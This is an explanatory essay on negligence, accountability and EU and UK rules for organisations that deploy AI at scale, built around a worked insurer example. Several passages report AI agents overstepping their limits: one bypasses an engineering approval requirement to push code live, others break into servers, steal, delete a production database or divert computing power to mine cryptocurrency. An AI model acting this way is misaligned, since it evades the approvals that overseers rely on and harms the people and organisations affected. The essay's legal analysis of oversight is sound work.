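# Duty of care and accountability when an organisation's AI does more than its people can check

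## The duty, the gap and a worked case

Duty of care is what an organisation owes to the people its artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect, and accountability is about who has to answer when one of those systems does harm. Courts and regulators developed both ideas for organisations where people made decisions slowly enough for others to check. Many organisations no longer work that way. An insurer, a bank or a public office can use software to settle more cases in a day than its reviewers could read in a month, although the reviewers are still officially the safeguard.

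*UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes firms moving from AI that assists a human decision to AI that decides and acts under human oversight. (The UKJT is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology.) AI agents have moved furthest in this direction. They plan and act through software tools, with little human input between instruction and result. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to book a holiday. The agent picks the place, searches for a hotel, buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes. A person could check every step, only the finished booking, or nothing.

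### Who is involved

The developer builds the AI model. Suppliers turn the model into a usable product, or provide the data, tools and hosting it needs. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A user is an individual who operates it, such as a claims handler. An affected third party is anyone else the outputs affect, including a customer whose claim the system refuses, even though that customer is a party to the insurance policy.

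Published lists divide the chain differently. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, brought together by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its list separates suppliers of tools, platforms and finished systems. The UKJT's list, at least as Tom Whittaker summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, has no entry for deployers, so an insurer that deploys AI would presumably count as a user.

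One organisation can fill several of these roles, but often different organisations each do part of the work, from defining the problem and labelling data to testing and deployment, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) sets out. Knowledge and control are then split between organisations. The IMDA group observed that model developers are usually best placed to shape what an agent can do and how safely it does it, but have little idea how anyone will use it. A deployer knows the use in detail but can change little about the model. The deployer does control whether to use the system, on which task, at what volume and with how many people watching.

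### Duty, liability and accountability

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to particular people. The duty exists before anything goes wrong. The standard of care is how careful the law requires the organisation to be, and an organisation that falls below it breaches its duty.

Legal liability is the obligation to compensate for harm or to bear some other legal consequence of it. Breaching a duty does not by itself create liability. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a paper by two engineers at Duke University, describes an audit system for fleets of machines that reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can record that someone broke a duty even when the breach changed nothing. Liability can also arise without carelessness. An insurer that refuses a valid claim owes the money under its contract with the customer, however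 carefully it chose its software. Outside a contract, the usual route to compensation is the law of negligence, which is based on the duty of care.

Accountability is broader than either. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a board of directors or an ombudsman. An insurer that settles with a customer but explains nothing has dealt with its liability without being held accountable. A regulator can also summon the insurer's head of claims to justify the company's checks even when no customer has been harmed.

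The software itself cannot bear any of this responsibility because, as the IMDA group put it, AI agents are not legal persons and nobody can meaningfully hold them to account. The Law Commission raises the option of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but thinks current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

### The worked case

Suppose an insurer has an AI system decide its claims. Every number below is an assumption or is calculated from assumptions, and none comes from a real insurer. Later sections use the same numbers.

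| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI decides | 200,000 a week | Assumed |
| Human reviewers | 10, with 30 review hours each a week | Assumed |
| Time to review one claim | 6 minutes | Assumed |
| Claims reviewed | 3,000 a week | 10 reviewers × 30 hours × 10 claims an hour |
| Coverage (share of outputs that the check examines) | 1.5% | 3,000 ÷ 200,000 |
| Serious errors | 1 in 10,000 decisions | Assumed |
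| Serious errors a week | 20 | 200,000 ÷ 10,000 |
| Cost of each to the customer | £2,000 | Assumed |
| Total cost to customers | £40,000 a week | 20 × £2,000 |

A serious error here is a valid claim wrongly refused. If the AI pays a claim it should have refused, the insurer loses money, but this does not count as a serious error. The error rate applies to all decisions, both payments and refusals, and the case does not specify how many claims the AI refuses.

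On these numbers, the AI makes 99.99% of its decisions without serious error, but over 52 weeks it wrongly refuses 1,040 people, who lose about £2.1 million between them. If the reviewers pick claims at random, they will read an average of 0.3 of the week's 20 serious errors, or about one every three weeks, and they may overlook some of those. The example also assumes that the error rate is known. A real insurer would have to find it out using the same ten reviewers.

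### Three ways for people to oversee the system

Manual oversight means people reading, approving or correcting an AI system's outputs, before or after they take effect.

The strictest form is approval before each action, which means the system can run no faster than its approvers. The insurer would need 20,000 review hours a week and 667 reviewers to approve every claim at six minutes each. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and remarks that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That is a little too strong, because checking a decision can take less time than making it, although a quicker check provides less assurance.

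An approval rule can also fail outright if the software can get round it. One member of the IMDA group described an AI agent that had repaired a fault in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise any change to the live system, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval requirement and put its repair into the live system.

Supervision with power to intervene lets the system run while a person watches, ready to stop or overrule it. This causes no delay, but the supervisor has to notice the problem in time. At 200,000 claims a week, spread around the clock, the AI decides one about every three seconds, so it decides about 120 more while the supervisor spends six minutes on a doubtful claim. Matthias thought supervision was impossible when the machine has information that the operator lacks, or when it works too fast, on too many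 variables, for a person to control it in real time. His example of the second was the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Slower systems can also wear a supervisor out. The IMDA group questioned how far anyone should have to watch an agent constantly in case it does something unexpected, especially as agents take on more tasks.

The third form is review afterwards, in which people read some or all of the outputs once they have taken effect. When they read a selection to judge the whole, the review is a sampling audit. Review afterwards doesn't slow the system down, but as volume grows, the same reviewers see a smaller share of the outputs. Whatever they find has already happened, so much depends on whether the organisation can undo it. The IMDA paper gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. That company can write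 a right to cancel within the week into its contracts. This is sensible, but it works only if staff finish each review before the right to cancel expires.

Organisations can combine forms of oversight. The IMDA group accepted that meaningful human involvement gets harder to sustain as agents become faster and more complex, and suggested monitoring for routine tasks and human authorisation for significant ones. This requires the organisation to know in advance which tasks are significant. An ordinary £2,000 claim looks routine, so if the AI is about to refuse one by mistake, the refusal could easily go ahead without human authorisation.

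### Four gaps

"Human oversight failed" can describe four different faults, and organisations that confuse them tend to buy the wrong remedy.

The coverage gap is that people review too few of the outputs. At the insurer, 197,000 of the week's claims go unread. Doubling the number of reviewers to 20 would still leave 194,000 unread.

The detection gap is that reviewers miss errors in the outputs they do read. Extra staff do not close it, because faulty output may look sound. The Law Commission notes that AI systems produce false statements that are often highly credible. In numerous cases, lawyers have used AI for legal research and then cited non-existent authorities in court, though each had the chance to check. The worked case does not set a figure for how many errors the reviewers catch, because that has to be measured.

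The timing gap is that errors take effect before anyone reviews them. If the insurer had 667 reviewers who never made a mistake but read each claim a day after the customer got the decision, all 20 customers would still receive a wrongful refusal. The insurer could then pay them, which would repair most of the harm. A later review can't reverse other harm, such as the exposure of private documents. The IMDA paper describes a hypothetical personal assistant agent that breaks into a storage company's servers to fetch its user's details and exposes other people's documents in the process, after which some of those people suffer identity theft.

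The accountability gap arises when harm occurs and nobody can be held to account for it, in law or in practice. Often the reason is that nobody assigned responsibility. The insurer's claims director relied on the supplier's accuracy figures, the supplier says the insurer chose the settings, and the developer disclaims all responsibility in its terms. Du and Chen describe the same circle of blame around factory robots, and say the logs seldom settle it because engineers built them for debugging. Nobody can tell from such a log who wrote a given line, whether the entries are in the right order or whether someone has removed any. On a benchmark they cite, the best automated methods for tracing a failure among several cooperating AI agents identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

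Vocabulary can widen this gap. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to explanations that stop at a system's "autonomous" behaviour, because people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where nobody is legally liable for what an AI system does, in a passage quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). That is the legal part of the accountability gap. The practical part can remain even where the law is clear, for instance when a customer never learns that the refusal was a mistake.

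Closing the accountability gap does not narrow the other three. If the insurer names a director who is accountable for every wrongful refusal, she will still have ten reviewers and 197,000 unread claims.

### The philosophers' responsibility gap

Some philosophers go further and argue that in certain cases nobody could *justly* be held to account. For Matthias, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control because the manual sets out what the machine will do, and if the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But neither of them can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while in use, and Matthias called the result the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps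 with Artificial Intelligence*, answered that he had described only one of at least four gaps. His was the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves the blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to each other what they did with the system's help, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system are unaware of their obligation to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to meet it. They also argued that the problem can arise without a learning machine, because large bureaucracies have long spread decisions over so many people that no single person is to blame. All four gaps concern human responsibility, not the number of outputs people check.

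Matthias's argument seems weaker for a deployer than for a single machine. The insurer's staff cannot predict which 20 claims the AI will wrongly refuse next week, but any of them can predict that it will wrongly refuse some, and the insurer chose to run it anyway. Some members of the IMDA group argued in this way that an agent's unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Matthias had set statistical knowledge aside because it guarantees nothing about the particular case. That is true of one lift on one afternoon, but it is much less persuasive for an organisation that makes 200,000 decisions a week. The UKJT's statement of July 2026 also favours holding people to account. In Whittaker's summary, English common law can already deal with liability for AI. The Law Gazette reports one reservation in the statement, that liability gaps may still emerge where an autonomous system made the decision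 and the claimant has to prove what caused the harm.

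## What negligence law asks of an organisation that deploys AI

Lawyers start with any contract, and the insurer's customers can rely on theirs. But a contract generally protects only the parties to it, a rule called privity, and the IMDA group saw this as the main limit of contract law where AI harms outsiders. A patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software has no contract with the company that built it, so he would usually have to sue in negligence.

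A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was not too remote. Common law countries share these elements with small variations. Lawfare explains that in the United States the elements differ from state to state, and the claimant must show that her case is more than 50% likely to be true. English courts use the same threshold and call it the balance of probabilities.

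The fullest account of how English courts might apply these elements to AI is the UKJT's final Legal Statement, published on 7 July 2026. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will consider it and find it persuasive. It deals only with unintended harm, and Whittaker notes that it leaves out data protection and the issues raised by public authorities' use of AI. It therefore covers only part of a benefits office's legal position.

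### Duty

Using AI makes little difference to a person's duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes her patient the same duty whether she reads a scan with software or with the naked eye.

The liability of the software's suppliers is less certain. The developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The UKJT also thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman find this surprising because it seems to penalise developers for fixing problems, but they expect the fear of being sued over a missing update to outweigh that disincentive. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee.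 Liability therefore tends to fall on application developers and deployers unless contracts shift it.

A duty of care requires both foreseeable harm and proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between claimant and defendant. The IMDA group applied the proximity requirement to its hypothetical assistant agent, which breaks into a storage company's servers. The company that supplied the assistant may have been best placed to prevent the break-in. But if it owed a duty to the storage company and to everyone with documents on those servers, it would come close to owing one to the whole world. However, suppliers intend their products to be used at scale, and customers already expect them to patch security holes. Some members added that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its relationship with the agent's potential victims.

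The insurer has no such difficulty, because it holds the name and policy number of everyone its AI decides about. English courts readily compensate for injury and damaged property, but they usually compensate for purely financial loss, such as a refused claim, only where the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In practice, the insurer's customers would therefore sue on the policy rather than in negligence. The negligence calculations below are still useful to the insurer, because a regulator or ombudsman assessing whether its checks were reasonable will probably weigh the same things.

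### Breach

The standard of care is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A professional meets it by acting as a responsible body of the same profession would have. This is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 medical case. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that it still applies to clinicians who use AI. As the tools improve, a responsible body of radiologists will practise differently, so the standard will change too.

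The UKJT goes into more detail about professionals. It is likely to be a breach to adopt a new system or use an untested supplier without proper checks, or to feed a client's confidential information into a system that doesn't protect it. Professionals should understand the tools they use, and may have to tell clients where they have used them. Leaving a system's outputs without human oversight is likely to be negligent. Refusing to use AI at all is also likely to be negligent in some circumstances, as when a radiologist misses a cancer that the available software could have detected.

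The remark about oversight offers limited guidance to an organisation working at volume. The insurer has people overseeing its AI, but they read only 1.5% of the claims. The IMDA group said that it was hard to determine what level of safeguards is reasonable, but noted that a deployer controls which data an agent may read, change or delete, and can add its own guardrails. Its list of possible errors by deployers includes using an agent for the wrong job and failing to test it periodically. An organisation can therefore fall below the standard before anyone has read an output. Warnings can count as part of taking care, but it is hard to know which risks to name for a general-purpose agent, and readers can't act on a notice that "agents can behave unpredictably".

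### The Hand formula and *The T.J. Hooper*

The American judge Learned Hand offered a more exact way to set the standard in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 federal appeals case. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sunk. The owner's employee, who could have raised the alarm in time, had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

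Suppose a reviewer at the insurer costs £1,000 a week and recognises every serious error she reads. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines every output and flags suspect ones for people to check. Suppose one is available for £10,000 a week and enables staff to stop 18 of the week's 20 wrongful refusals.

| Precaution | Extra cost a week (B) | Extra serious errors stopped or put right | Harm avoided a week (P × L) | Negligent to leave out? |
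|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more reviewers | £10,000 | 0.3 | £600 | No |
| 657 more reviewers, enough to read every claim | £657,000 | 19.7 | £39,400 | No |
| Automated monitor | £10,000 | 18 | £36,000 | Yes |

On these figures, the insurer would not have to hire anyone, but it would be negligent not to buy the monitor, even if the monitor prevented only six errors. It would have to hire ten more reviewers only if a wrongful refusal cost the customer more than about £33,000. An ordinary insurance claim involves far less than that, but the harm from a cancer missed by a hospital's software could easily exceed it.

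The order in which the organisation buys these safeguards also matters. With the monitor running, only two wrongful refusals a week get through, worth £4,000. Ten more reviewers checking claims at random would then catch an average of 0.03 errors a week, worth £60.

The insurer might reply that every other insurer relies on spot checks. Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Only one tug line regularly supplied receivers, but Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that a trade's usual practice is often what care requires, but that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device, and the courts make the final decision. Once effective monitors are on sale at a reasonable price, other insurers' practices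 are evidence of what is reasonable, but not a complete defence.

English courts weigh similar factors without the formula: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how burdensome it would be to prevent, and how valuable the activity is. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951) the House of Lords found a cricket club not liable to a woman hit by a ball in the road outside, because batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. English judges do not always defer to common practice either. In *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords held that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

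Hand himself would probably have distrusted the table. He wrote in a 1949 opinion that the factors can seldom be given numbers.

The table especially understates the reviewers' value, since the £600 includes only the errors they catch. A reviewer who finds one wrongful refusal may also find out why the AI made it. If the AI misreads one hospital's invoices, and correcting this prevents five wrongful refusals a week, the correction saves customers £520,000 over the next year, which is what ten reviewers cost for a year. The ten extra reviewers would find about 16 serious errors that year, so they would pay for themselves if just one led to a correction of that size. The insurer also needs a sample to estimate its error rate and to check that the monitor leads to 18 of the 20 being stopped. If it dismissed its reviewers to pay for the monitor, it would soon have no good evidence for either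 number.

The calculation also leaves out the time staff spend checking everything the monitor flags, including false alarms. The formula treats £2,000 as the same loss whoever bears it, although some customers can wait for the money and others need it to pay the rent.

### Causation

The usual test for causation is whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expects this test to work in most cases involving AI, but it produces an odd result when AI is used at high volume.

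A customer whose claim the AI wrongly refused should win on this point if the breach was the missing monitor, because the monitor would have led the insurer to stop 18 in 20 such refusals, so it is 90% likely that hers would have been stopped. She loses if the breach was a failure to employ ten more reviewers. They would have read only another 1.5% of the claims, and would almost certainly not have read hers. To succeed, she would have to show that a careful insurer would have read more than half of all its claims, which takes over 330 reviewers. An insurer could therefore review far too few claims for years without any one customer being able to prove that this affected her claim. Her best hope would be to show that a larger sample would have exposed a systematic fault before her claim came in.

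The other difficulty is evidence, and the IMDA group disagreed about how serious it is. Some members thought that a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a trained model, while others pointed out that courts have always dealt with claims that are hard to prove. Many AI agents explain their reasoning as they work. A court could treat that explanation as evidence, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

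English judges can work around some of these gaps. A&O Shearman explain that if a defendant failed to keep records, the court may draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably. This gives an insurer a good reason to keep its logs. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the result changes.

Where several parties were at fault, a claimant may not need to satisfy the ordinary test of causation. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, repeat the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Each plant materially contributed to the damage, and that may be enough. In *Fairchild* (2002) the House of Lords went further and accepted a material increase in the *risk* of harm,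 because nobody could prove scientifically which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. Nobody has yet extended *Fairchild* beyond personal injury, so it is of little help to someone who lost £2,000.

A later event can also break the chain of causation between the breach and the loss. A knife maker is not generally liable for a stabbing, and the UKJT would treat a criminal's misuse of AI in much the same way. But according to Freshfields, the UKJT thinks the developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable where the AI acts by itself, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

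A claimant's own conduct can reduce their damages. The UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that another road would avoid the hazard.

### Remoteness

A defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable. The IMDA group distinguished this from foreseeing that there is some risk of harm, which matters for the duty of care. The defendant generally need not have foreseen how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which the group cites, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, it exploded, and he was badly burned. The defendant was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

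Much of what people call unpredictable in AI is unpredictable only in how it happens. The group's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it must have known that a trading agent could lose people money. Similarly, nobody at the insurer can guess the strange reason for the AI's next wrongful refusal, and the law does not require them to.

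Much depends on how broadly the court describes the type of harm, and the group admitted that the distinction can be hard to draw. If the insurer's system sent a customer's medical file to a stranger, a court could call the harm "loss from faulty claims handling", which is foreseeable, or "exposure of private records", which is less obviously foreseeable if the system was never meant to send files to anyone. In the storage company hypothetical, some members thought that breaking into a server was wholly out of proportion to booking a class. Others answered that everybody knows agents do unexpected things. That argument would make any harm foreseeable, even though knowing that something unexpected will happen is not the same as foreseeing a particular type of harm.

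The UKJT's wording concerns *acts* of a foreseeable kind, whereas the test of remoteness concerns *harm* of a foreseeable type. Theft by a trading agent might cause a foreseeable type of harm without being a foreseeable kind of act. No English court has yet had to choose between the two tests in an AI case. The difference should matter less over time, because each reported incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The IMDA paper already cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and another agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. An organisation that now gives an agent the power to delete customer records could hardly call the loss of those records unforeseeable.

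### Liability without carelessness

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not cover AI because, the UKJT reasons, software is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. An employee who misuses the software can commit a wrong, however, and the employer may then be vicariously liable for it.

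An organisation can make itself harder to sue by replacing staff with software. If a hospital clerk carelessly sends a patient to the wrong clinic and the delay harms him, he needs to prove only the clerk's carelessness for the hospital to be liable. If software makes the same mistake, he has to prove that the hospital was at fault in how it chose, tested or supervised the software.

Non-delegable duties close part of that gap. An organisation that owes one can give the work to others but remains responsible if it goes wrong. Employers owe employees a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil suffered serious brain damage in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for the contractor's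 negligence. The UKJT applies the same idea to an NHS Trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and it would then have to claim a contribution from the developer.

Mishcon de Reya says that anyone who owes a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm they had to guard against. This may go further than *Woodland*, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe as making one party liable for the *negligence* of another. If the developer was as careful as the Trust and the tool still failed, the Trust could argue that it is not liable because nobody was negligent. The courts have not settled this. Non-delegable duties are rare and usually involve someone in the defendant's care, such as a pupil, a patient or a prisoner. An insurer handling claims probably owes none.

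### The first rulings

Very few AI liability cases have reached court. In each of the two best-known cases, a company tried to disclaim responsibility for information its software had given the public.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said that customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that the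 airline could not expect him to check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind any other court or tribunal.

The Munich case involved a much larger audience. Google displays an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that, for searches that included words such as "scam", the summary described a publishing house and its subsidiary as known for dubious business practices. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the Regional Court Munich I, a court of first instance, granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they reasoned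 that the overview uses its own words, that it made claims found in none of the sources, and that the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. It said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* covered the case in June.

This was not a negligence case, and German courts can order a defendant to stop making a false statement without finding that the defendant was careless. Both companies still argued that the public could have checked the information, and both lost on that point. The UKJT gives disclaimers more weight. It thinks a company that clearly labels a chatbot's output as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to count as having made the statement. The two views may be compatible, since the Munich judges found that nothing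 in the overview itself suggested it might be unreliable. A disclaimer would be little use to the insurer anyway, because a refusal letter in the insurer's name is the insurer's decision, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### Negligence or strict liability

Negligence law gives no remedy to people harmed by AI when everyone involved took reasonable care. Under English law, they can recover compensation only if a contract, a non-delegable duty or the product liability statute applies, and that statute mostly covers AI built into physical products. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will impose strict liability, which does not require victims to prove fault, for defective AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026.

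Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that neither negligence nor product liability is adequate for AI-based robots, because their actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls this kind of argument technological exceptionalism and notes that human decisions are imperfect too. Ramakrishnan, who examines the companies that build foundation models, defends negligence, with qualifications.

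The distinction between the type of harm and the manner in which it happens already answers much of the foreseeability argument. Some of the IMDA group also argued that autonomy is the organisation's choice, so an organisation that gives an agent a web browser and lets it work unsupervised accepts the risk of what it might do. This seems right for organisations working at volume, since they can predict the total harm even if they can't predict the victims.

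Supporters of strict liability have a better argument, which applies even when the harm is foreseeable. Suppose the insurer buys the monitor and does everything else the Hand formula requires. Two people a week, or 104 a year, are still wrongly refused, and all of these errors are foreseeable. In negligence the insurer would owe these people nothing. Their insurance contracts protect them, but people without a contract, such as those whom a bank's fraud software wrongly reports to other lenders, may have no such protection. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the liability rule also affects how much of an activity people do. Under negligence, a careful firm can double the number of decisions it automates, and so double the remaining harm, without paying any more compensation. Under strict liability it pays for every error, so it has to count that cost when it decides how far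 to expand.

The IMDA group heard several objections to strict liability. Courts have traditionally kept it for dangerous activities and defective products, where the possible harm has some limit, whereas an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. Firms that invested in testing would be liable on the same terms as firms that did not. Users who no longer bore the risk might become careless. The objection about testing seems weak, because a firm that tests its system should be liable for fewer errors. Some members replied instead that even a careful firm had deployed an agent it knew was unpredictable. The worry about unlimited liability is harder to dismiss. To contain it, the group discussed confining strict liability to high-risk uses or to dealings with consumers, capping the amount, or keeping negligence but making the defendant disprove fault.

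The cost would be small for decisions like the insurer's. The two errors left each week cost £4,000 across 200,000 claims, or 2p a claim. No comparable figure exists for an agent that can break into other people's servers, and a cap would matter far more for such an agent.

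## What statutes and regulators require of deployers

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards what that care would have involved. Statutes and regulators' rules are more specific, but each covers only certain organisations, decisions and technologies, so a deployer has to start by working out which ones apply. That depends on where the people it affects are, what each decision concerns, and whether anyone in the organisation built or altered the system. The best-known AI statutes in Europe and America, for example, mostly don't cover the insurer's claims decisions, and the rules that do apply to the insurer were not written with AI in mind.

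### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds deployers based in the Union. It also binds deployers based elsewhere if the system's output is used in the Union, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A British insurer that uses AI to decide claims for customers in France would have to check whether the Act applies to it.

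Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because their purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but does not mention claims. A system that refuses a claim for a stolen car is therefore probably not high-risk, while a benefits office's system that refuses housing support probably is. It is hard to see why the Act covers the pricing of a health policy but not the refusal to pay out on one, since a refusal can cost the customer far more.

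An insurer outside the high-risk rules still has some duties. The Act requires every deployer to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although since July 2026 it has made explicit that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. EU data protection law also lets people demand human intervention when a wholly automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and UK law gives a similar right.

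For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties.

| Duty | What Article 26 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Follow the provider's instructions | How detailed the instructions must be |
| Oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | How many people, and how many outputs they read |
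| Input data | Make sure any data the deployer controls are relevant and representative | How to test this |
| Monitoring | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | How often, and how many errors are too many |
| Logs | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | When a longer period is appropriate |
| Suspension | Stop using the system and notify the supplier and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk | How hard to look for such a reason |
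| Notice | Tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | When and in what form |

Article 14 places a matching duty on the provider, the Act's term for the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), overrule an output and stop the system. Because these are things people must be *able* to do, a provider could argue that its system complies if a trained person could reverse any decision, even if nobody reads 98.5% of them. A regulator could answer that oversight on that scale is not effective, especially since under Article 14 oversight should match the system's risks and autonomy. Neither argument has been tested, because the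 duty does not apply yet.

Article 26 ties monitoring to the instructions for use, so the provider strongly influences how closely the deployer must watch the system. If the only instruction is to "review outputs regularly", the deployer has almost no guidance and would do better to ask, before buying, what error rate the provider expects and how to detect a worse one. The Commission now has to publish guidelines on applying Article 26, and these may be more specific.

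The duty to suspend depends on what the deployer already knows. A benefits office with the same volume, error rate and number of reviewers as the insurer would find serious errors so rarely that each would look like an isolated slip. It might never find a reason to suspend the system, because it had checked so little of the output.

Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A pattern of refusing benefits to disabled applicants would probably qualify, though a single wrongful refusal might not.

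Banks and other financial institutions that are already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

An inspector would want proof of all this. The privacy professionals' association IAPP says the evidence should include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. How long the deployer keeps its logs also matters. Six months of logs would cover about 5.2 million decisions at the insurer's volume, but if the deployer kept only those and discovered a fault eight months after it began, it would have no logs from the first two months.

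#### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. It cited late technical standards and member states' slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26.

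A system already on the market or in use when the duties begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private company therefore has a reason to deploy before the duties begin, although the exemption may not last long if its supplier regularly replaces the underlying model.

A deployer becomes a provider, with much heavier testing and documentation duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An insurer would do the last of these by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to price life policies. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by handing over documents, describing known failures and allowing tests, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.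 Developers of general-purpose models will presumably add that condition to their terms, and the insurer would then have to meet the provider's duties without their help.

### The Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, strict liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 falls mainly on their manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same day, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive mostly forbids states to be stricter or more lenient, but they can differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer may escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. A company operating in several countries therefore has to check each national statute.

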